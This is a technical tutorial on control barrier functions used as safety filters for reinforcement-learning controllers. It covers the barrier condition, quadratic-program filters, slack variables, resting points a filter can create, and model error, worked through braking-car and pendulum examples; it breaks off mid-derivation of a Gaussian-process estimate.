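# Control barrier functions with reinforcement learning: keeping learned controllers inside a safe region

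## Reinforcement learning, safe regions and the barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of a machine's state that measures how much margin the machine has left before an accident becomes unavoidable. If a controller never lets this margin shrink too fast, the machine stays inside a chosen safe region for as long as it runs. Engineers developed CBFs for cars, drones and walking robots with hand-designed controllers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program instead learns a controller by trying actions, collecting a score and gradually changing its behaviour to raise the score. RL can find good controllers for systems that are hard to analyse, but it needs something like a CBF to protect against accidents during learning, since a CBF provides safety without helping with the task itself.

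Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, presented what they describe as the first algorithm to combine barrier-function controllers with RL that learns without a model of the system. How much of the barrier function's protection carries over to a learning controller depends on how good a model of the system the engineer can supply and on whether anyone can find a valid barrier function.

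### Learning by trial and error

RL treats control as a loop. At each step the program, or agent, observes the state x, applies an action u, and receives a number called the reward along with the next state. For a car the state might be its position and speed, the action the force on the brakes, and the reward the progress made since the last step. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards:

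r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the action value Q(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and then following the policy. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted estimate for the next state and moves the critic's earlier estimate towards that sum. It then adjusts the actor to pick actions with higher estimated values. This is how deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) works, one of the two learning algorithms that Cheng and colleagues combined with barrier functions.

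Reinforcement learning requires exploration because an algorithm cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. It has to depart from what currently looks best, typically by adding random noise to the policy's output. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the safety problem to exploration, during which an agent may take an unsafe action because it might lead to a better reward. A penalty for crashing does not help much at the start, because the critic has no data on crashes until some happen.

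A policy can also remain dangerous after exploration ends. Suppose that driving fast earns a car one extra point per run but causes a crash in one run out of 200, and that each crash loses 100 points. Crashes then lose half a point per run on average, which is less than the point gained, so the policy that maximises reward drives fast. Discounting makes this worse: with γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that lies 200 steps ahead counts as only about 13 in the present decision. A designer can raise the penalty, but has to guess how large it must be, and the early crashes still happen. In 2019 Cheng and colleagues gave this as the reason most successes of RL in controlling physical systems had stayed in simulation, where a failed run does no damage.

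### Limits on expected cost

The standard fix within RL is the constrained Markov decision process. The designer adds a cost, for instance 1 for every step the system spends in a forbidden state, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that this limit on expected cost is weaker than a constraint that must hold at every step. It also differs from a chance constraint, which requires the whole run to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

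A limit on expected cost can allow unsafe runs. Suppose a policy drives perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and spends ten steps off the road in the other. If each step off the road has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the policy's expected cost is 0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0.1. A limit of zero would in theory prevent this, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero in practically every run. But the algorithm has to estimate the cost from runs. Cheng and colleagues point out that without a model, a learner finds out about safety by interacting with its surroundings, so it may violate the constraint before it has learned to respect it.

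Guerrier and colleagues call such constraints soft because they push the policy towards safe behaviour in the long run but do not correct individual actions. A hard constraint changes an unsafe action before the machine carries it out, both during and after training. Other methods fall in between and cap the probability of a violation. Barrier functions give hard constraints when the engineer's model of the system is exact, and probabilistic ones when the model includes an estimate of its error. In both cases the engineer needs some model of how actions change the state, which model-free RL was meant to avoid.

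### Permitted states and safe states

The model nearly always has a particular form. In a control-affine system the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the action once the state is fixed:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of x, f(x) is the drift (what the system does when the action u is zero), and g(x) describes how strongly and in which direction the action pushes. Both f and g can be nonlinear in x, but u must enter linearly, so terms such as u² or sin u are not allowed. Forces and torques enter the equations of motion this way, so many vehicles and robots fit this form. A discrete-time version gives the next state instead of the rate of change, with its own f and g.

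The designer then decides which states to permit. These states form the constraint set, which for a pendulum might be all angles between −1 and 1 radian. Telling the controller to stay inside this set is not enough, because a permitted state can still make a violation unavoidable. For example, a car that has not yet hit a wall may already be going too fast to stop.

Let d be the car's distance to the wall and v its speed towards the wall. The action u is the braking deceleration, anywhere from 0 to a limit a. Distance shrinks at the rate v and speed shrinks at the rate u:

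ḋ = −v  and  v̇ = −u

The car's dynamics are control-affine, with f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, −1). The constraint set is d ≥ 0, because the only requirement is that the car not hit the wall. Some states in this set are still unsafe, because no controller can prevent a later collision. For example, a car 5 m from the wall, approaching at 8 m/s with a maximum deceleration of a = 4 m/s², satisfies the constraint but cannot stop in time, because its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 8 m.

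The safe region has to leave such states out. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a safe set as a part of the constraint set with the property that, from each of its states, some sequence of allowed actions keeps the system in that part for ever. For the car this is the set C of all states with h ≥ 0, where

h = d − v²/(2a)

The value of h is the distance that would remain between bumper and wall after an emergency stop. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general method, which follows any chosen evasive manoeuvre forward from each state and sets h to the smallest margin along the way. With full braking as the manoeuvre and distance as the margin, this gives the same function, because the distance is smallest at standstill, where it equals d − v²/(2a).

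The same thing happens in more complex systems. Wang and colleagues computed the largest safe region for a small vehicle on a race track, with a state made up of position, heading, speed and turn rate. The region fills most of the track at low speed but shrinks away from the edges as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to slow down or turn. With a maximum braking rate of 1 m/s², the vehicle needs about 1.1 m to slow from its top speed of 1.5 m/s to its minimum of 0.1 m/s, in a workspace of 6 m by 4 m.

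A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every path that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. In this field, "safe" means that a set inside the constraint set is forward invariant. Full braking makes the car's region C forward invariant, but it is not a practical way to drive, so a learning controller needs a way to identify other acceptable actions. It cannot check every possible future, so the barrier condition tests only the present state and action.

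### The barrier condition

The oldest result of this kind comes from Mitio Nagumo, who studied systems without control input in 1942. Suppose that the region is C = {h ≥ 0}, that h is smooth, and that its gradient ∇h is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Then C is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. In other words, the margin h must not be falling where it is zero. Nagumo's condition does not constrain states in the interior, so a controller built on it alone could let the car roll towards the wall with its brakes off until h reaches zero, then brake fully. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that control laws that act only at the boundary are discontinuous and can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

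Researchers introduced barrier certificates in the 2000s to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. The name comes from the barrier terms that optimisation methods add to an objective function to keep a search away from forbidden regions. According to the history in Ames and colleagues, these certificates in effect required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout, and the first functions called "control barrier functions" kept that requirement while letting the controller choose the action. The requirement guarantees safety, but it never lets the margin shrink, however large it is. For the car it becomes −v + vu/a ≥ 0, which means u ≥ a whenever the car is moving, so even a car a kilometre from the wall would have to brake as hard as it can.

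The 2016 paper by Aaron Ames, Xiangru Xu, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada, which followed two conference papers, relaxed this into the form that people use today. An action u meets the barrier condition in state x if

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is ḣ, the rate at which the margin changes under that action. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region, α(h) is large, so the margin may fall quickly. As the state nears the boundary, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and on the boundary the condition becomes Nagumo's. A control barrier function is an h for which every state in the safe region has at least one allowed action that meets the condition, where "allowed" means within what the motors or brakes can deliver.

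The most common choice for α is a straight line through zero, as *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes. If α also denotes the slope of that line, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −αh, and the constant α is called the barrier gain. Ames and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 overview that work on viability theory, a branch of mathematics about staying within constraints, had already used the special case ḣ ≥ −h.

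The proof that the condition keeps the state inside takes one line when α is linear. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(αt) h] = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh) ≥ 0

So e^(αt)h never decreases, which gives h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0). If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. For a nonlinear α, we compare h with the solution y of ẏ = −α(y) that starts from the same value. The margin h never falls below y, and y slows down as it approaches zero and does not cross it, provided α is not infinitely steep there.

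The published theorem also requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous in the state, which rules out jumps, and the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. Without the gradient requirement, a state can satisfy the barrier condition up to the boundary and still leave the region. Suppose a state x moves on a line with h = x³, so that the region is x ≥ 0, and x decreases at constant speed 1. Then ḣ = −3x², which equals −α(h) for α(h) = 3h^(2/3). This α is strictly increasing and zero at zero, so the condition holds all the way to the boundary, yet the state crosses it. The theorem excludes this case because the gradient of x³ is zero at x = 0.

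Conversely, if C is closed and bounded, the gradient condition holds, and some suitable controller can keep the system in C, then h meets the barrier condition for some α. Ames and colleagues take this to mean that the barrier condition is as weak as a guarantee of invariance allows. That is fair, but the theorem shows only that some α works, and it may not be the one a designer has picked.

An earlier variant used a reciprocal barrier, a function such as 1/h that grows without limit near the boundary. It gives the same protection inside the region but is undefined or useless outside it, and noise and modelling errors sometimes push real machines out. In the version based on h, α(h) is negative when h is negative, so any action that meets the condition makes h rise and moves the state back towards the region.

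### The braking car in numbers

For the car, the gradient of h with respect to (d, v) is (1, −v/a), so

ḣ = −v + vu/a

With α(h) = h, that is, a gain of 1 per second, the barrier condition is −v + vu/a + h ≥ 0. Solving for the action gives

u ≥ a(1 − h/v)

Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall, moving at 8 m/s, with maximum braking a = 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is 64/8 = 8 m, so h = 2 m, and it must brake at no less than 4 × (1 − 2/8) = 3 m/s². At the same speed but 30 m from the wall, h = 22 m and the required braking is negative, so the car need not brake. At 8 m, h = 0 and the car must brake at the full 4 m/s².

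This h is valid everywhere in the region, because full braking gives ḣ = −v + v = 0, which meets the condition whenever h ≥ 0. An allowed action therefore always exists, and the minimum braking the formula requires never exceeds a. A car that always brakes exactly as hard as the condition requires has h = 2e^(−t), so it keeps getting closer to the wall without touching it, with 0.74 m of margin after one second and 0.10 m after three.

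The gain determines how late the car may begin braking. In the state just described, a gain of 0.5 raises the minimum braking from 3 to 3.5 m/s², and a gain of 4 lowers it to zero. All of these gains are safe in the model, but they differ in how much of the margin the car may use and how soon.

Since the condition is linear in u, a single flat boundary separates the actions that meet it from those that don't. For the car, this boundary is a minimum braking rate. A safety filter uses the boundary to replace an unsafe action proposed by the policy with the nearest action that meets the condition.

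### Discrete time

A learned controller acts in steps, and between one decision and the next the state jumps. A condition that applies only at the boundary is then worthless, because the state can leap from well inside the region to well outside it in one step without ever landing on the edge. The discrete-time barrier condition applies at every state in the region:

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t),  with 0 < η ≤ 1

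The proof applies the condition at each step. After one step h is at least (1 − η)h(x₀), and after t steps it is at least (1 − η)^t h(x₀), which is never negative if h(x₀) is not. Cheng and colleagues build their method on this form and cite for it a 2017 paper by Ayush Agrawal and Koushil Sreenath, which applied discrete control barrier functions to the navigation of two-legged robots. Reciprocal barriers have the same weakness in discrete time. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) switched to the version based on h because the reciprocal version could not describe a system that had reached the boundary or left the set. Under the condition above, a system that starts outside the set has a negative h(x₀), and the lower bound (1 − η)^t h(x₀) rises towards zero. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) uses this to show that the system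 converges back to the safe region, as long as actions that meet the condition remain available outside it.

The gain η plays the role of α. A small η lets the margin fall by only a small fraction per step, which keeps the state further from the boundary. With η = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be inside the region. Cheng and colleagues describe η as the strength with which the barrier pushes the state inwards. This can mislead, because a larger η forces a quicker return from outside the region but loosens the constraint inside it. The two gains match exactly for linear α. If the continuous condition holds throughout a step of length Δt, then h at the end of the step is at least e^(−αΔt) times its value at the start, so η = 1 − e^(−αΔt). For example, a gain of 1 per second and a step of 0.1 seconds give an η of about 0.095.

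Applied to the car, with a step of 0.1 s and η rounded to 0.1, the condition requires h to be at least 1.8 after the step. Holding the braking rate u constant over the step gives

h(next) = 1.2 + 0.205u − 0.00125u²

and the smallest u that reaches 1.8 is 2.98 m/s², close to the 3 of the continuous calculation. The u² term is tiny but has a consequence. Even for a car with the simplest possible dynamics, the discrete condition is no longer linear in the action, because h contains the square of the speed. Wang and colleagues warn that finding the nearest safe action in discrete time is in general a nonconvex problem, one in which a solver can get stuck in a solution that is not the best. Cheng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting h to functions that are linear in the state, h = p·x + q, and by combining several of them into a region with flat sides. That keeps the computation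 easy, and it excludes the curved boundary d = v²/(2a) that the car actually has.

The discrete form has the advantage of needing no derivatives. Kushwaha and Biron observe that one can evaluate it directly from recorded transitions (a state, an action and the next state), which RL collects anyway. Their review uses the opposite sign convention, with h ≤ 0 as safe, so all its inequalities point the other way.

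### Relative degree

The algebra also shows why plain distance, h = d, fails as a barrier. Its derivative, ḣ = −v, does not contain the action, so neither does the barrier condition, −v + αd ≥ 0. If the condition is false at a given moment, no action, including braking, can make it true at that moment.

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it with respect to time before the action appears. For h = d it is two, since the second derivative of d is u. For h = d − v²/(2a) it is one as long as the car is moving, because h already contains the speed, which the brakes change directly. At standstill the action drops out of ḣ, but ḣ is then zero and the condition still holds. Limits on position nearly always have relative degree two or more in machines driven by forces. In an example from Ames and colleagues, the rule that a walking robot must place its foot on a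 stepping stone has relative degree two. Their cruise control rule, that the gap to the car ahead must exceed a fixed number of seconds of travel, has relative degree one because it includes the speed.

A standard remedy for a high relative degree builds the barrier in stages. From h = d one forms a new function h₁ = ḣ + α₁h, which for the car is α₁d − v, and then imposes the barrier condition on h₁, whose derivative does contain the action. This is a high-order control barrier function. With both gains equal to 1 the result is

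u ≥ 2v − d

In the earlier example, 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, this requires braking at 6 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 4. No allowed action meets the condition, even though the state is safe and h₁ is positive. The region can also include unsafe states. At 10 m and 10 m/s, h₁ is zero, so the state counts as inside the region, although the car needs 12.5 m to stop. Wang and colleagues also found on their race track that the region from the high-order construction contained many states outside the largest safe region, because the construction ignores the limits on acceleration.

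These limits are what make barrier functions hard to find. If the action is unlimited and appears in ḣ everywhere, then any such h is a valid barrier function, as *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) states, because a large enough action can always satisfy the inequality. The car's h works with real brakes because its formula, derived from school physics, includes the braking limit a. Most machines have no such formula. Wang and colleagues consider building a safe controller fairly simple once a barrier function is available, but finding the function much harder. Sum-of-squares programming and learning are two ways to find one.

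## The safety filter: correcting each action with a quadratic program

For the braking car, the barrier condition was a minimum braking rate, so a filter only had to compare the policy's braking with that rate. On a machine with several motors, many actions meet the condition. A safety filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal, because only the policy has learned about the task. The controller finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

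### One control step

At each step the policy looks at the state x and proposes an action u_RL. The safety filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_RL‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

and the machine carries out the solution u. The first constraint is the barrier condition and the second states what the motors can deliver. If the proposed action already meets both, the smallest change is no change, and the proposal goes through untouched. Otherwise the filter moves it just far enough. The machine then reaches a new state, and the cycle starts again.

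This is a quadratic program (QP), meaning that its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. The barrier condition is linear in u even when f, g and h are complicated functions of the state, because the filter solves only for u, with x fixed at its measured value. Then ∇h·f + α(h) is a single number and ∇h·g is a row of numbers, one for each motor, so the condition requires a weighted sum of the motor commands to be at least a certain value. This QP has exactly one solution whenever at least one action meets all the constraints.

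Cheng and colleagues use the discrete-time condition. Their program solves for a correction to the policy's proposed action and applies the actuator limits to the sum of the two. Because their h is linear, the constraint is linear in the correction. It also includes a margin for model errors. *CBF-RL* (2025), which filters actions while training robots, gets a linear constraint by replacing the discrete-time condition with the continuous-time one.

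### The solution for a single constraint

With one barrier and no active motor limits, nobody needs a solver. Let w = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), the list of numbers that gives how strongly each motor raises h. Let ψ be the left side of the barrier condition for the proposed action:

ψ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u_RL) + α(h(x))

If ψ ≥ 0, the proposal stands. If ψ < 0, the filter has to raise the left side by −ψ with the shortest possible correction. Any part of the correction at right angles to w makes it longer without changing the rate of h, so the best correction points along w and has the form λw. It raises the left side by λ‖w‖². Setting ψ + λ‖w‖² = 0 gives λ = −ψ/‖w‖², and so

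u = u_RL − ψw/‖w‖²

*Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, where λ is half the multiplier of the barrier constraint. Geometrically, the formula projects the proposal perpendicularly onto the flat boundary of the allowed actions. It fails only where w is zero, meaning no motor affects h at that instant.

When the braking car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s, with maximum braking of 4 m/s² and a gain of 1, w = v/a = 2. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², then ψ = −8 + 2 + 2 = −4. The correction is 4 × 2/4 = 2 m/s², so the filtered action is 3 m/s², which matches the minimum found earlier.

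With one motor, the filter can clip the projected action to the motor's limit, but with two or more, the clipped action may no longer satisfy the barrier constraint. Suppose the barrier requires 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2.8, each command must lie between −1 and 1, and the policy proposes zero for both. The projection gives (1.12, 0.56). Clipping the first command to 1 lowers 2u₁ + u₂ to 2.56, below the required 2.8. A QP that includes the motor limits returns (1, 0.8), raising the second command to compensate for the limit on the first.

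### Several constraints, and the cost of solving

Robots usually have several constraints at once, one for each obstacle and joint limit. A solver handles them easily on a single machine. Training is harder because RL runs thousands of simulated copies, and each copy needs a new solution at every step. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that its main computational difficulty is solving many QPs along each training path and differentiating through each one. *CBF-RL* uses only one linear constraint so that it can use the closed-form solution, as does *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to push and carry things.

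Merging the barriers into one is another way out. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, replace M barriers h₁, …, h_M with the smooth function

−(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M))

The merged margin never exceeds the smallest of the individual margins and lies at most (log M)/β below it. The merged region is therefore inside the true one, and the closed form applies again. However, the merged region can exclude some safe states. With ten barriers and β = 5, the merged margin can be 0.46 lower than the true one.

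Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, found a formula that keeps the barriers separate. Write each constraint as bᵢ·u + cᵢ ≤ 0, and call a constraint active if it holds with equality at the solution. If the active constraints are known, one can treat them as equations and ignore the others. With their vectors bᵢ as the columns of a matrix B and their constants in a vector c, the solution is

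λ = (BᵀB)⁻¹(Bᵀu_RL + c)  and  u = u_RL − Bλ

For one constraint, this is the projection above. In the two-motor example, the barrier and the limit on the first motor are both active, and the formula gives (1, 0.8) directly.

The active set is not known in advance, and the number of candidates grows combinatorially with the number of constraints. Checking a single candidate, however, takes little computation. A candidate is correct if no entry of λ is negative and every constraint left out of the set holds strictly. Since the state moves continuously, the set that was active at the last step is usually still active. The algorithm therefore tries that set first and calls a solver, or searches through the candidates, only when the check fails.

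In a simulation of three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, with 54 barrier constraints and 18 input limits, the algorithm needed the solver at only 112 of 2,000 steps. On average, it computed the action 6.74 times faster than a solver called at every step. In a simulation of an aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, it searched for a new active set at only 8 of 3,000 steps. Aerospace engineers have another reason to avoid using a solver inside the flight control loop, because it requires certification for every flight scenario and may fail to return an answer in time. In an RL test with 4,096 parallel environments, the algorithm also made training iterations considerably shorter, and the gain grew with the number of obstacles.

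On randomly generated programs, a solver was faster than trying every candidate set when the action had few dimensions and there were many constraints, but slower when the action had many dimensions and there were few constraints. The formula assumes that a solution exists. Two barriers can each be valid and still conflict, for example when avoiding the car in front requires braking at 3 m/s² or more and avoiding the car behind requires braking at no more than 2 m/s². Even a single barrier can require more than the motors can deliver.

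### A pendulum that the filter cannot hold

The pendulum that Cheng and colleagues used as a test shows how this happens. It stands upright at θ = 0, and the controller applies a torque u between −15 and 15 to keep the angle between −1 and 1 radian. With mass and length 1, g = 10 and a time step of 0.05 s, their equations of motion become

ω(next) = ω + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15u

θ(next) = θ + 0.05 ω(next)

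where ω is the angular velocity. The natural barrier for the upper limit is h = 1 − θ. With η = 0.5, the discrete barrier condition allows the pendulum to use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step. At θ = 0.9 the margin is 0.1, so the next angle must not exceed 0.95:

0.9 + 0.05ω + 0.0294 + 0.0075u ≤ 0.95

Suppose the pendulum is moving outwards at 1 rad/s and the policy proposes a torque of +5. That would take the angle to 1.017 and out of the region. The condition allows a torque of at most −3.9, so the filter applies −3.9, and the next angle is exactly 0.95. At higher speeds the condition asks for more than the motor has:

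| Angular velocity at θ = 0.9 | Torque must be at most | Torque applied | Next angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | −3.9 | −3.9 | 0.950 |
| 3 rad/s | −17.2 | −15 | 0.967 |
| 4 rad/s | −23.9 | −15 | 1.017 |

At 3 rad/s no allowed torque meets the condition, but full torque still keeps the pendulum inside the region. A looser gain would fix this case. With η = 1 the condition only requires the next angle to be at most 1, and a torque of −10.6 is enough. At 4 rad/s no gain helps, because the pendulum is still inside the region but every torque the motor can produce puts it outside at the next step. So h = 1 − θ is not a control barrier function for this pendulum under its torque limits. It fails because, like plain distance for the car, it does not depend on speed.

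With η = 0.5, the pendulum can get into such a state even if the filter is on from the start. Suppose the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the policy proposes full torque, +15, at every step. The filter leaves the first two actions unchanged, after which the pendulum is at 0.34 rad and moving at 4.6 rad/s. In the third step, the filter reduces the torque to 11.7. In the fourth, the condition requires −25, but the motor can only give −15. After the fifth step, a quarter of a second from the start, the angle is 1.07 rad, even though the model is exact and the filter braked as hard as the motor allowed.

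With η = 0.1 the same policy would stay inside, because the condition then caps the next velocity at twice the current margin, and the pendulum never builds up more speed than the motor can remove. But this works only if the pendulum starts slowly. In effect, the safe region is smaller and has a speed limit, which a valid barrier would include explicitly. Cheng and colleagues report that their filtered learners never left the region in simulation. Their policies may never have pushed this hard in one direction for so long, or their gain may have been smaller. They say that their method assumes a valid safe region, and that without one the system may reach states where it cannot remain safe.

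### Slack variables

When no action meets the constraints, the program has no solution, and as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes, the filter then returns nothing at all. A machine in motion needs some command. The standard remedy adds a slack variable ε ≥ 0 to the barrier condition, with a penalty on its size. In the discrete-time form, with u as the filtered action, Cheng and colleagues minimise

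‖u − u_RL‖ + Kε

subject to h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_t) − ε

with K very large, for example 10¹². The motor limits stay hard, because no penalty makes a motor stronger. The relaxed program always has a solution. For the pendulum at 4 rad/s the solution is full braking with ε = 0.067. Braking continues over the next step, the angle peaks at about 1.05 rad, and the pendulum then turns back towards the region. Cheng and colleagues call this graceful degradation, which seems a fair description of this case.

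With the linear penalty Kε and a large enough K, the slack is exactly zero whenever the motors can meet the condition. For the pendulum, K must exceed 133, since removing one unit of violation takes 1/0.0075 = 133 units of torque. Many filters instead use a quadratic penalty Kε², which generally leaves a small violation at every finite weight. Suppose the pendulum is again at 1 rad/s, the proposed torque is +5, and the objective squares the correction. With K = 10⁶, the remaining slack is 0.001, which hardly matters. With K = 10⁴, it is 0.043, and the filter applies a torque of +1.8 where the hard condition requires −3.9. The motor can supply −3.9, but the larger correction would increase the objective by more than the smaller violation would reduce it.

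Slack also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the slack never exceeds some value ε. Adding ε/η to both sides of the relaxed condition gives

h(x_{t+1}) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(x_t) + ε/η)

This is the ordinary barrier condition for h + ε/η, so the controller keeps the system inside the larger set {h ≥ −ε/η}, but not necessarily inside {h ≥ 0}. With ε = 0.067 and η = 0.5, the pendulum's limit would move from 1 to 1.13 rad.

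The lemma of Cheng and colleagues requires the slack to stay below ε everywhere in the larger set, including the part outside the original region. The pendulum does not meet this condition. The set θ ≤ 1.13 contains states with arbitrarily high speed, and once the motor is at its limit, each additional rad/s requires another 0.05 of slack. No finite ε covers all these states, so with h = 1 − θ the lemma gives no guarantee, however large the penalty. A designer has to bound the speed in some other way before the slack can have a bound. More generally, Kushwaha and Biron argue that slack turns strict safety into a penalty that someone has to tune and monitor.

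Some designs apply the slack to a different constraint. In control theory, the program often includes a second constraint that draws the system towards a goal, using a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that some action can always reduce. Lin, Chong and Murguia (2025), in *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the barrier constraint stays hard and the slack loosens only the goal constraint. When the two conflict, the machine gives up progress towards the goal to stay safe. The program still has no solution if the motors cannot satisfy the barrier constraint even without the goal constraint.

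### Getting stuck

A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot on a plane has a velocity equal to its command, ẋ = u, and its goal is the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centered at (0, 3), and the policy u = −x heads straight for the goal. If the robot reaches (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle, the policy's action is (0, −4.5), which points directly into the obstacle. On the boundary, the filter removes the inward component of the action. This action has no other component, so the filtered action is zero and the robot stays there forever. The filter has added a second resting point to a controller that would otherwise come to rest only at the goal.

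For this policy the trap is mostly harmless. If the robot is slightly to one side of that point, its proposed motion has a small sideways component. The filter doesn't change this component, which carries the robot round the obstacle. A robot gets stuck only if it approaches exactly along the centre line, and even then the slightest disturbance frees it.

Now change the policy to u = −(6x₁, x₂), which also reaches the goal from everywhere but corrects sideways error six times as fast. Let φ be the angle between the robot's position on the obstacle's edge and the top. While the filter holds the robot on the edge, it slides away from the top at the speed

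sin φ × (3 − 7.5 cos φ)

For angles below about 66° this is negative, so the robot slides back towards the top, because the policy's pull towards the centre line is stronger than the tendency to slip round the side. Every robot that lands on this part of the edge ends at the top and stays there, and a small push no longer frees it.

The obstacle and the factor of six come from Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. They studied the program with the added goal constraint rather than a pure filter, and found the same kind of trap. One of their simulated paths starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, and never reaches the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021), by Tan and Dimarogonas, locates all the possible resting points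 under such programs, some of which can lie in the interior of the safe region.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pure filter creates new resting points only on the boundary. At a new resting point the filter must be active, so the barrier condition holds with equality, ḣ = −α(h). Since ḣ is zero at rest, α(h) is also zero, and therefore h = 0, which is the boundary. The paper also shows that these points do not depend on the choice of α, so raising or lowering the gain changes how the robot approaches a resting point but does not move it.

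A designer cannot always remove these new resting points. For a system with a two-dimensional state and a single bounded obstacle, Mestres, Chen and colleagues proved that if each new resting point is either stable or a saddle (a point that nearly all nearby paths eventually leave), their number is odd, with one more saddle than stable points. The example matches this result, with one stable point at the top of the obstacle and a saddle 66° to either side. At least one resting point therefore always remains, and the best case is a single saddle. Chen and colleagues show that adjusting the policy and the filter together can reach that case. In a worse case, given as an example by Mestres, Chen and colleagues, a whole line segment on the boundary consists of resting points, whichever linear stabilising controller the designer picks.

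Besides settling at a resting point, a filtered system can run off to infinity. Take a cart with position y and speed v, whose motor sets its acceleration, and let the safe region be v ≥ y − 1. The barrier h = v − y + 1 is valid if the motor has no limits, since the motor acts on v directly. But a cart at y = 2 must move outwards at 1 m/s or more to stay in the region, and the further it gets, the faster it has to go. A policy that would have returned the cart to the origin now drives it away forever. This is due to the region more than the filter, because any controller that keeps the cart in the region does the same. Mestres, Chen and colleagues proved that such a region exists for every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables. If the unsafe states instead form a bounded obstacle, every path that starts within a given bounded area stays bounded when α is linear with a steep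 enough slope.

In three dimensions, a filtered system can also circle endlessly. In one example, the unfiltered state spirals around an axis towards the origin, and a ball of radius 1 sits on that axis, centred 2 units from the origin. On the far side of the ball, the filter cancels the inward and forward motion and leaves only the rotation, so the state keeps moving around a circle of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface. A steep enough linear α rules out such cycles in systems with a two-dimensional state, but this cycle exists for every α because it lies entirely on the boundary, where α(h) is zero.

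## Model error, sampling and faulty sensors

A safety filter predicts the effect of each action from a model, and the guarantees described so far assume that the model is exact. With a wrong model, the filter can approve an action that takes the system out of the safe region. In the pendulum test of Cheng and colleagues, the filter uses a nominal model in which mass and length are both 1.4 instead of 1. According to that model, one time step gives

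θ(next) = θ + 0.05ω + 0.027 sin θ + 0.0027u

whereas the true coefficients of sin θ and u are 0.0375 and 0.0075. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at 0.9 rad, η is 0.5 and the policy proposes a torque of +10. The next angle must not exceed 0.95. The nominal model predicts 0.948, so the filter lets the torque through, and the pendulum moves to 1.004 rad, outside the region. With the true model, the filter would have allowed a torque of at most 2.75.

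The same error can also make the filter too cautious. If the pendulum is moving outwards at 1 rad/s, the nominal model requires a torque of −7.7, although −3.9 would be enough. The model underestimates the motor's effect, so it underestimates both the harm of an outward push and the benefit of braking.

### Learning the error from data

Cheng and colleagues add an unknown term d(x) to the model:

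x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + g(x_t)u_t + d(x_t)

Every observed transition gives one measurement of this term, namely the difference between the state that followed and the state that f and g predicted. A Gaussian process (GP) turns these measurements into an estimate of d at any state, together with a standard deviation for the estimate. It relies on a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how closely the values of d at two states should agree. With the measurements collected in a vector y, the estimate μ and its variance σ² at a state x are

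μ(x) = k*ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k*

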